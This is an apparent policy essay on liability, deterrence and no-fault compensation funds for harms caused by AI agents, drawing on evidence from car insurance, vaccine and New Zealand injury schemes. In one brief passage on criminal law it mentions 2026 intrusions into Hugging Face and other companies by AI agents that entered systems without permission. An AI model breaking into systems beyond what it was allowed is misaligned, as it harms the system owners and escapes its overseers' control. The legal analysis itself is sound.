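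*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found higher fatal accident rates under no-fault in data on all US states from 1968 to 1994. It allowed for the possibility that states may adopt no-fault because they already have many accidents. A working-paper version, which also adjusted for speeding, alcohol and road type, put the increase at between 5.5% and 9.9%. Without these adjustments, no-fault states had the lower rate from 1982 to 1994, at 18.6 compared with 21.9 for the same distance driven in the other states, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. But the other states also had more speeding, more drinking and more driving on dangerous rural roads.

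Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, which could itself make drivers less careful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) tried to separate the two changes by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, using data from 1970 to 1998. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that limiting drivers' liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which across the whole country would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. States that set a higher threshold for suing also had more deaths, as one would expect if liability deters. But when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

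Earlier researchers reached conflicting results. According to Cohen and Dehejia, Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that deaths increased under no-fault, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Another analysis, of accident trends from 1967 to 1989, found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the states that adopted it. The studies that find an increase do more to separate the effect of no-fault from the effects of other changes, so a modest increase seems more likely than none, but its size is uncertain.

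Insurance itself may have a similar effect. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2%. *On the road again*, an analysis of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates in states that required drivers to buy more cover.

Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever the law says, because they may be killed. If limiting their liability still makes them less careful, it could have a larger effect on a software company, whose managers are not physically at risk when its agent fails. But companies also worry about customers and regulators, and they may calculate costs more carefully than drivers do.

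Cummins and his colleagues recommended much higher premiums for drivers with bad records, rather than an end to no-fault. Such premiums would make car insurance less like the flat levy and more like the levy based on a firm's own record.

Under workers' compensation in the United States, injured employees receive benefits without proving that anyone was careless, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue. A large employer's premiums rise with its own claims, which gives it a financial reason to prevent injuries, while a small employer pays something closer to its industry's average. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that American workplaces would have had over a fifth more deaths without the scheme. It deterred employers without proof of fault because they had to pay for many injuries that they would never have paid for under negligence law.

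In medicine, requiring proof of fault does not guarantee deterrence either. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most found no association between a greater risk of malpractice liability and better care. One likely reason is that insurers tend to set doctors' premiums by specialty and location more than by individual record, so a careful surgeon pays about as much as a careless one nearby. For the patient injured by the triage agent, this suggests that replacing malpractice claims with a no-fault fund might weaken deterrence among clinicians only slightly. The evidence is less relevant to the developer, which can change the product for every hospital at once.

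### Current and proposed law for AI

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

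The injured patient could therefore have a claim against the developer even though its engineers did everything properly. But the directive does not make developers pay for all the harm their products cause. If a triage agent makes fewer mistakes than experienced nurses, a court might decide that it is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and the patient would lose. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, the developer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

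The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because stakeholders could not agree, leaving these claims to each country's own law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The withdrawal matters most to people injured by a careless hospital or employer. The directive would have done little for the patient in the hospital case, because no one was at fault.

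In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had exercised "all possible care", unless someone had substantially modified the system. A court could infer a design defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from one.

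If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would allow a court to hold the deployer, such as the hospital, liable in its place. This resembles Shavell's proposal to make a second party pay when the first cannot, provided the second has some control over the risk. A hospital that might be held liable has a reason to check whether a developer has enough money or insurance before buying its agent. But hospitals may also avoid small developers with good products.

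The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures released in July 2026, goes further for the largest accidents. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

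The injured patient would get nothing under this bill, because one injury is far below the threshold. But the bill adds up the deaths a developer's models cause over twelve months, so a hundred deaths from bad rankings would meet the threshold even if they happened at different hospitals. This matters for software, which can make the same mistake in many places. The threshold still leaves a gap in the incentive, since a developer whose models cause 99 deaths in a year owes nothing under the bill, though victims could sue under other laws.

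When several developers contribute to one model, for example when one company trains it and another adapts it, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable. This protects victims if one developer goes bankrupt. The developers divide the cost in proportion to what each contributed. This does not fully solve Shavell's problem of shared costs, because a developer that expects to recover most of the money from the others has less reason to pay for a precaution itself. The bill exempts hospitals and other users from its own liability rule and forbids developers to pass the cost on to them by contract.

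The bill calls the development of these models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already carries strict liability in American law. Courts normally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018) argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake, because a dangerous activity does not become less harmful when more people take it up. Few companies train the largest models, so developing them could meet the traditional test anyway. Shavell's argument matters more for everyday use of AI agents, which is no longer uncommon.

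By contrast, a bill considered by Illinois lawmakers, SB 3444, would protect developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to qualify, developers would have to show that they had not acted intentionally or recklessly, and publish safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, arguing that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also warned against inconsistent rules in different states.

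SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for a covered harm even if it had omitted a sensible precaution through ordinary carelessness, as long as it had not been reckless and had published its reports. In the worked example, the developer would therefore avoid no damages by spending the $40,000. The reports might still encourage safety if customers or regulators acted on them.

The best argument for limiting liability is that AI developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. If a model helps researchers find a cure, patients gain far more than the developer earns. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit may hold back a product that would do more good than harm. This is a reason to subsidise useful products or reduce damages, but not a particular reason to excuse carelessness.

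### Crimes without a criminal

In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human is culpable. They propose shifting the focus of criminal law from who deserves punishment to how to deter such acts.

A legislature could impose a fixed penalty, without proof of fault, on a company whenever its agent enters someone else's system without permission. This would help in cases like the 2026 intrusions into Hugging Face and other companies, where prosecutors would struggle to prove that any human intended a break-in. The penalty would give the company a reason to check whether a test environment is really disconnected from the internet. An agent might also avoid break-ins if its developer trained it to treat penalties as costs, but the developer would need a reason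 to train it that way.

Deterring companies without proof of fault does not require criminal convictions, because a civil penalty creates the same financial incentive as a criminal fine of the same amount. A conviction would also condemn a company that took every reasonable precaution. Imprisoning someone who was not at fault would be unjust, even though, as Shavell notes, the threat of prison could deter people who have too little money to fear a fine.

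### Losses no company could pay

Liability deters the largest accidents least. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant because it can lose only its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

Even a large AI developer could cause losses greater than it could pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A precaution that reduced the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion to society. It would be worth only $50 million, a twentieth as much, to a strictly liable developer, which can lose no more than its $50 billion. The Future of Life Institute's bill describes catastrophic harms as too large for any victim or deployer to absorb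 or insure against. Some would be too large for the developer as well, but the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets.

Requiring companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance would help, but has drawbacks. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements can exclude companies whose activities are worthwhile. He adds that compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how much care a company takes. An insurer that cannot judge an AI developer's safety work would charge careful and careless developers the same. It might also refuse to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

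Another option is to tax the risk before any harm happens. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could never pay for the harm, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. A tax on AI developers could work the same way, and nobody would have to find a culprit or wait for a disaster. But someone would have to estimate the probability of harm, and an underestimate would make the tax too low by the same proportion. Pollution authorities often have years of measurements, but there is no record of trillion-dollar AI accidents on which to base an estimate.

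For these risks, governments probably have to require particular precautions directly, as they do with nuclear plants. Regulators may choose the wrong ones, because they usually know less than the company about what works and what it costs. But a developer has to comply with a testing requirement whether or not it could pay for the disaster the testing is meant to prevent.

### Harms nobody could foresee

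Courts sometimes excuse companies for freak accidents. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes, injuring people nearby. The usual justification is that making the mining company pay would not prevent such accidents, since nobody takes precautions against something they cannot imagine.

Shavell gives several reasons to doubt this. Courts may find it hard to tell which accidents were foreseeable, and companies that can plead ignorance have less reason to learn about the risks. Almost any accident also seems very unlikely if described in enough detail. A court could call the triage failure unforeseeable because nobody had predicted that this agent would misjudge this combination of symptoms on a busy Saturday night, even though everyone knew it would sometimes misjudge patients.

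A developer can also prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. If one in twenty of its earlier releases caused a costly failure that nobody had predicted, it can expect more such failures. Having to pay for them gives it a reason to test for longer, or to start with three hospitals instead of three hundred. The European rule weakens this incentive by excusing developers from paying for undiscoverable defects, though the developer has to show that the defect was undiscoverable.

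Some harms might surprise even a developer that had tested for years and had no history of such failures. The prospect of paying for such a harm would not have changed what the developer did before the accident. The case for payment would then depend on an injured patient's need for money and care, and on whether the developer, its customers or taxpayers should provide them.

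## How would a no-fault fund pay people harmed by AI?

Few AI incidents lead to compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how companies and governments responded to AI incidents, found payments in 65 cases, about 6% of the total. AI companies made most of the payments. The patient injured by the triage agent needs money, though not every incident has such a victim.

The designers of a no-fault fund must decide which injuries it covers, how claimants prove what caused them, how much it pays and who finances it. They must also decide whether claimants can still sue and whether the fund can recover its money from a careless company. Three existing schemes differ on these points. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, covers 16 routine vaccines. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme has covered almost all accidental injuries since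 1974. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving car's insurer to pay the people the car injures.

| | US vaccine programme | New Zealand scheme | British self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A covered vaccine caused the injury | An accident or medical treatment caused the injury | The car caused the accident while driving itself |
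| Who pays | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose | Employers, earners, motorists and taxpayers | The car's insurer |
| Can the claimant sue? | Only after going through the programme | Not for compensation | Yes |
| Can the payer recover the money? | In principle | Rarely | Yes, from whoever is legally responsible |

### Proving what caused the injury

The vaccine programme spares many claimants the hardest part of the proof, which is showing that the vaccine caused their injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. If a claimant's injury is on the table and began in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, though the government can still win by proving another cause. Everyone else has to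 show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause, using a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

Court officers called special masters decide the claims, but the two sides settle many of them first. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which reviews the medical evidence, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling lets the programme pay people even when nobody is certain what caused their injuries.

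The health secretary can change the table, and factors other than science also influence it. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from vaccination. In January 2021 it published a rule removing them, but later withdrew the rule. AI companies would have an interest in which harms from their products a similar table listed.

A no-fault scheme can still turn almost everyone away. Americans who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which is separate from the main vaccine injury programme. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the CICP had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) states that the main programme paid about 85% of the claims it decided between June 2024 and November 2025. The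 two programmes receive different claims, and some of the CICP's refusals were for missing medical records. But the CICP also has no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines, requires stronger evidence of causation and gives people only a year to apply.

### Awards and delays

The vaccine programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If the injured person dies, the estate receives $250,000. Neither figure rises with inflation. New Zealand pays for treatment and rehabilitation, replaces 80% of lost earnings up to a ceiling, and adds a lump sum for serious permanent impairment. The British insurer owes ordinary court damages, which are usually more generous.

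By August 2026 the vaccine programme had paid out about $5.6 billion. It had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, although claimants have done much better in recent years. The average award in the 2025 fiscal year was about $138,000. Lawyers received 31% of that year's payments, partly because the programme also pays them for losing cases that were reasonable to bring. In return, lawyers may not take a share of their clients' awards.

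A no-fault claim can still take years if the parties disagree about causation. Congress wanted vaccine injury claims decided within 240 days, but HRSA puts the average at two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 government audit that found claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism accounted for part of this delay, but other claims still took about three and a half years.

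### Who pays in, and who can sue?

The vaccine tax is $0.75 a dose, whatever the manufacturer's safety record, so it resembles the flat levy in the worked example. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Claimants must go through the programme before suing for more than $1,000. They can then accept its award or reject it and sue, but the law generally bars lawsuits over unavoidable side effects.

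Claimants can also leave if they have no decision after 240 days. The Congressional Research Service describes one lawyer who had filed and withdrawn about 320 claims so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine. An AI fund with a similar exit and similar delays would not spare developers many lawsuits.

New Zealanders with a covered injury cannot sue for compensation, though they can seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. Employers in dangerous industries pay higher levies for workplace injuries, but earners' levies and general taxation fund compensation for injuries from medical treatment. If the triage agent injured a patient in Auckland, workers and taxpayers would pay for the compensation, and an overseas developer would pay nothing.

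The British Act separates paying the victim from deciding who should finally bear the cost. The insurer pays first, then can claim the money back from anyone legally responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer. The insurer still needs legal grounds for that claim, so any argument over fault or defects takes place between two companies with lawyers and engineers, after the injured person has been paid. The insurer can refuse to pay car owners for their own injuries if they knowingly failed to install safety-critical software updates. No car had qualified as self-driving by 2025, so nobody yet knew how well insurers would recover their costs.

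An American fund for oil spills similarly pays victims first when the responsible party cannot or will not, and then pursues that party for the money (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation). Pursuing the responsible party keeps some of the deterrence that a flat levy loses.

### Proposals for AI funds

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Ha-Chi Tran proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under official supervision while regulators relax some of the usual rules. The fund would operate alongside existing strict liability. Most sandboxes leave companies liable for any harm, and Utah's law expressly exempts the state from liability. Tran points out that relaxing a safety rule can also weaken an injured person's case, because breaking such a rule is often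 the best evidence of negligence. Tran's main reason for involving the state is that it helps create the risk when it designs and supervises the test. Tran adds that victims would avoid difficult lawsuits, small companies could afford to take part, and the public would trust the tests more.

The paper does not give a detailed design for the fund. A shorter companion paper, Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits or supplement them, and how government and industry should divide the cost.

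*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes funds modelled on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors if a bank fails. AI companies would pay into a fund for their sector, with riskier companies paying more. Membership would be compulsory, since otherwise the safest companies would leave and the rest would have to pay more. Companies would pay in advance so that the money was there when someone needed it. Victims who accepted an award would give up the right to sue, an idea taken from Tracy Pearl's proposed fund for self-driving car crashes.

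Their schemes are for cases in which a lawsuit would probably fail, because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because suing would be too expensive or complex. To qualify, claimants might have to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and if the fund disagreed, they would have to argue the opposite in court.

A proposed European Union fund would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury caused by any system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, whether or not the system was defective. Developers would pay into the fund, or distributors would if the developer is outside the EU. Courts would still handle claims for property damage and financial losses, and the fund might be able to reclaim its money from whoever was responsible.

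Haykel writes about AI agents and also covers financial harm, such as purchases an agent makes without permission. He does not settle on one design, but he suggests trying small funds first, in areas such as financial services, because nobody has enough data on agents' failures to set contributions accurately. Mandatory incident reports could supply some of that data. He also considers hybrids, including funds that pay first and recover the money later, and funds that leave the most serious injuries to the courts.

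Each of these funds would struggle with harm that crosses borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's liability is unclear. Tran draws on vaccine and nuclear schemes but does not propose a particular institution, because governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one soon.

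### The hospital patient makes a claim

Suppose the hospital is in a country with a European-style fund. The patient first has to learn that software set the order of the queue, and the hospital would probably have to disclose this. The patient then submits medical records, and the hospital provides the agent's log. Coverage is straightforward because the injury is physical and the AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk.

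Causation is harder to prove. The fund spares the patient from having to trace the harm to a design choice or work out which company is responsible, both of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as difficult. But the patient still has to show that the low ranking caused the injury. Haykel writes that a fund need only verify that harm occurred and belongs to a covered category, which makes proving a claim sound easier than it is.

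Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with this condition suffer the injury even with prompt treatment, and 50 do when treatment starts hours late. The delay accounts for 30 of those 50 injuries, so there is a 60% chance that it caused a given patient's injury, and the fund pays in full. If 30 of every 100 would suffer the injury even with prompt treatment, the chance falls to 40% and the patient gets nothing.

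In the second case the delay injures 20 patients in every 100, and a fund that requires proof that the delay "more likely than not" caused the injury pays none of them. The fund could instead pay all 50 injured patients 40% of their losses. The total would then match the harm the delay caused, although 20 people would receive too little and 30 would receive money for injuries they would have suffered anyway. Settlements in the vaccine programme may be a rough version of this.

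The fund also needs something to compare the agent with. Emergency departments cannot treat everyone at once, and an experienced nurse might have ranked this patient just as low. But if the fund asks what a good nurse would have done, it comes close to asking whether the triage was negligent.

New Zealand has run into this difficulty. Its scheme covers a failure to treat someone in time, but in 2017 the country's Court of Appeal held that a failure means falling short of some standard, whether or not anyone was negligent. The patient might do better to argue that the agent was a tool used in treatment that failed, which the scheme also covers. The hospital might reply that triage is a decision about allocating scarce resources, since the scheme excludes injuries that result solely from such decisions.

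If the patient proves causation, the fund calculates the award. Suppose the $10 million of harm in the worked example consists of $6 million for care, $2 million in lost earnings and $2 million for pain and suffering. Under the vaccine programme's rules, the patient would receive $8.25 million. If the patient had died, the family might receive only $250,000, so a fund that copies those rules should change the death award.

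Once the patient accepts, the fund can consider whether to recover the money. If the developer had skipped a safety test, the fund could sue it for negligence. Here everyone took proper care, so the fund would bear the cost unless the developer was strictly liable. Even when the fund recovers nothing, the right to recover gives it a financial reason to find out whether anyone was careless, which claimants may still want to know after they are paid.

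### Harms that do not fit an injury table

Doctors can usually date a physical injury and compare it with thousands of others, but many harms from AI leave no such record. Suppose a bank's software rejects 300 of 1,000 creditworthy women, but would have rejected only 200 of 1,000 equally creditworthy men. About 100 women lost a loan because of discrimination, but nobody can tell which 100. Each rejected woman has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so none could show that discrimination probably caused her rejection. Most would not know they had anything to claim for.

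Lost benefits are easier to measure than the consequences of losing them, because the agency knows what it stopped paying. In the Netherlands, tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back. The government later offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and those with larger losses could claim more. The flat sum meant that parents did not have to prove every consequence, but working out who qualified and how much more they were owed still took years.

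New Zealand covers psychological injury mainly when it follows from a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work, so someone who developed a serious mental illness after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably get nothing. The European design would cover a recognised psychological injury, but a table of onset periods would be little help with an illness that developed gradually or began before the person used the chatbot.

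Tran cites discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy as reasons individual companies cannot handle all the harm from AI. The vaccine programme is least suited to harms like these. The European design does not cover most of them because it leaves purely financial losses to the courts. Haykel would write separate payment schedules for different kinds of loss, which could work for an unauthorised purchase with a receipt. Neither approach would much help the women refused loans. A regulator that ordered the bank to reconsider all 300 applications might help them more than a fund could.

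### When one failure injures hundreds of people

An insurer can predict roughly how many car crashes it will pay for in a year because crashes happen separately. A faulty software update, however, can injure people in many places at once. The developers in the worked example together paid $20 million a year into their fund. If an update to one triage agent injured 500 patients and each lost $10 million, the bill would be $5 billion, or 250 years of contributions. A fund with $100 million in reserve could pay each patient 2% of their loss.

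Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a crisis was highly unlikely to empty an AI fund, though they acknowledged this might change. Their view was more reasonable in 2019, before so many businesses depended on the same few models.

Tran suggests arranging cover in layers, as countries do for nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country responsible for the plant adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. Even these sums would not cover the triage disaster. In the United States, reactor operators have to contribute after a serious accident at any operator's plant, so nobody has to hold the full amount in advance. AI developers could make the same commitment, but some might be unable to pay when called on.

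The nuclear treaties also make one company, the plant's operator, responsible for every claim. It is less clear who the operator would be for AI. Tran warns that the company closest to the victim may be a start-up with little money, using a much larger company's model. Making the model's developer pay would give victims a better chance of being paid, but the developer may know little about how its customers use the model.

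### Does a public fund subsidise AI companies?

In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran calls the sandbox fund a form of "innovation subsidy". Tran argues that small companies, especially in poorer countries, cannot risk ruin over a harm they could not have foreseen, and that without help only large companies will be able to experiment. The 2026 paper gives more weight to the objections that the public could end up paying for the losses while companies keep the profits, and that AI is not as clear a public good as vaccination. Tran concludes that state backing is easiest to defend where the government is closely involved in the risk, as it is in a sandbox or when it deploys the system itself.

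That limit seems right, but the vaccine precedent offers less support for public money than Tran suggests. Congress acted because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, and by 1984 only one American company still made the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Tran acknowledges that no one has shown that liability rules have held back AI. The vaccine programme also pays its awards from a tax on vaccines, so it is a better precedent for the industry-funded schemes that Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose.

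*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance would cover unexpected harm from AI more efficiently than liability without fault, as it already does for medical bills and car accidents. This would work for people with good insurance. But health insurance does not replace lost earnings, many people have no long-term disability insurance, and potential victims would pay premiums for a risk that developers create.

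Developers and hospitals can buy insurance too. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI, and suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so under a negligence rule a patient harmed without negligence would get nothing. The British rule for self-driving cars solves this by making the insurer liable to the victim. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to hospitals that use triage agents. The hospital's insurer would pay the patient and then recover what it could from the developer, and taxpayers would not need to finance a fund.

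## What do harmed people want besides money?

Even if the hospital's insurer pays the triage patient in full, the patient may want to know why the agent ranked them so low, whether it is still misjudging people, and who decided to use it. Most of the evidence about what harmed people want besides money comes from people harmed by ordinary medical care and from families bereaved by the September 11 attacks. The evidence from people harmed by AI is mainly public statements, many by parents who are suing.

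### What injured patients tell researchers

In 1994 Charles Vincent and two colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. *Patient expectations of fair complaint handling in hospitals* (Friele and Sluijs, 2006) reports that two thirds of them wanted financial compensation. But about 90% ticked each of three other reasons: they wanted an explanation, they wanted the doctors to realise what they had done, and they did not want it to happen to anyone else. They found fewer than 15% of the explanations they had been given satisfactory.

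Vincent's team reached these people through five law firms that represent patients, and over 70% of the respondents had suffered serious, long-term effects. People who had minor injuries or never called a lawyer might have answered differently. It is also easy for people to agree with every reason when they are ticking them on a list.

The results change a good deal when researchers ask for one main reason. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, describes a survey of 728 patients in *Behavioural insights into patient motivation to make a claim for clinical negligence* (2018). Twenty of them also gave long interviews. *NHS Figures Show Why People Make a Medical Negligence Claim*, a page by Simpson Millar, a law firm that represents claimants, gives some of the answers. Preventing similar incidents was the main reason for 35%, and holding the clinicians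 to account for 21%. Only 6% named compensation, and another 8% named financial help in coping with the future. This is compatible with Vincent's two thirds, since people can want money but have a different main reason.

Many claimants may have sued because they had no other way to find out what had happened. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that 71% of those surveyed thought the hospital or clinic had done nothing at first to investigate. NHS Resolution points out that about three quarters of the incidents took place before the law required hospitals to be open with patients about such harm, so hospitals may have improved since.

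People who complain to a hospital care less about money than people who sue it. Friele and Sluijs surveyed 424 people who had just complained to Dutch hospitals. Preventing a recurrence was at least very important to 94% of them. The professionals admitting any mistake they had made was of the highest importance to 84%, an explanation to 65%, and an apology to 41%. Only 7% wanted financial compensation. People who mainly want money presumably go to a lawyer instead, so neither the Dutch 7% nor Vincent's two thirds applies to injured patients in general.

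### When money is available separately

New Zealand provides a better test because patients there seek compensation from the accident scheme, not the courts. If they want something else, they can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who does not award damages. Their choice between the two is some evidence of what they want, regardless of the reasons they give.

Researchers examined the claims and complaints that followed hospital admissions in 1998, and found 582 claims and 254 complaints from patients whom medical care had injured. Of the complaint letters, 154 were clear enough to classify:

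| What the letter asked for | Share of letters |
|---|---|
| Action to prevent similar harm | 50% |
| An explanation | 34% |
| Compensation | 18% |
| Discipline or punishment | 12% |
| An apology | 10% |

Nearly all the people who asked for preventive action wanted a change to the system, while 6% of complainants wanted a review of a clinician's competence. Of 48 people whose relative or friend had died, 28 wanted to protect other patients and only four wanted sanctions against the clinician.

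People probably wanted money more than their letters suggest, since they had little reason to request it from an official who could not award it. Their actions are more informative. About three quarters of the complainants never claimed compensation, although claiming was free. But more than twice as many injured patients claimed compensation as complained. Those who claimed were more likely to be of working age or permanently disabled, as one would expect if people seek money when they have lost earnings or need care.

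Bereaved families were much more likely to complain than to claim compensation. The scheme often paid little more than funeral expenses after a death, so some families may have complained because it was the only thing worth doing. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they wanted something other than money.

The study also leaves out nearly all harmed patients. Care in New Zealand hospitals harmed more than 50,000 patients that year, and fewer than 2% of them appear among the claims and complaints. Harmed people often stay silent elsewhere too. In a survey about significant illnesses and injuries, people held someone else responsible for 26% of them but filed a lawsuit over only 2.4%. Researchers know much less about what the people who stayed silent wanted, if anything.

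### What September 11 families thought they were giving up

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a fund that paid an average of about $2 million per death. To accept, families had to give up the right to sue, and about 97% did. Critics called the awards blood money and a bailout for the airlines, according to *Victims fund can't match loss* (Scott, 2006).

For *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), Gillian Hadfield asked survivors and relatives how they had seen the choice between suing and taking money from the 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund. They thought that giving up a lawsuit also meant giving up a way to obtain and publicise information, get a public finding about who was responsible, and make sure that something changed. Craig's *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (2008) reports that Hadfield surveyed and talked to more than 150 people. Over half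 of those who used the fund called the decision difficult. Some worried about the lack of accountability, and some felt that the money was meant to keep them quiet.

The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that money was enough. The most important reason people gave for choosing the fund was to avoid the distress of a lawsuit. Others wanted to be paid sooner, or doubted a lawsuit would achieve much.

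The September 11 attacks had obvious culprits, but only a quarter of the people Hadfield surveyed thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility. Respondents also held airline security firms, the intelligence agencies and the president responsible. Even knowing who hijacked the planes, families still did not know how the hijackers got through security, or whether better fireproofing would have saved lives. Questions like these can sometimes be answered even when no one is to blame.

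Hadfield draws a similar distinction in *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Silsby, 2008). She is concerned more with who gets to decide than with whether to blame anyone. A lawsuit lets an ordinary person make an airline's president answer questions about a death. She recommends either letting people take compensation without giving up the right to sue, or creating a forum with a simpler version of a court's powers to investigate.

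Hadfield's sample has limits. She reached some participants through other victims and relatives, and people with strong views may have been more willing to talk. The people who sued most clearly preferred something else to the fund's money, but she could survey only 10 of roughly 100, too few for statistical analysis.

### Are people embarrassed to say they want money?

A sceptic will say that nearly everyone ticks preventing harm to others because it is a nobler reason than money, and nobody likes to admit suing for money, especially over a dead relative. The sceptic can also point out that the British claimants had chosen a procedure that mainly provides money.

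This is partly right. The 94% who wanted to protect other patients probably include some who would not have mentioned it unprompted, as only half of the New Zealand letters asked for preventive action. But two thirds of Vincent's respondents said they wanted compensation despite any embarrassment, and embarrassment cannot explain why so many New Zealanders did not seek compensation they could have claimed for free. The British claimants had few other ways to force a hospital to answer, so going to court does not prove that they cared mainly about money.

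Another way to deal with the problem is to ask people what they would do instead of asking about their motives. In 2021 researchers gave a series of imaginary choices to 1,029 people in the UK who had been harmed in NHS care or had a close relative who had. Participants said whether they would claim compensation if, for example, the NHS had apologised or the award were larger. For less serious injuries, the researchers estimated a 43% chance of claiming under the worst conditions. An apology and a satisfactory investigation cut this by 22 percentage points, while a quick and easy government scheme raised it by 14. When the scheme was combined with the apology and investigation, the chance fell by 11 points. Larger awards also made people more likely to claim.

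The choices were hypothetical, and a third of participants gave the same answer every time. Still, the results suggest that money and honest treatment both matter, and that a fund that only makes claiming easier would receive more claims.

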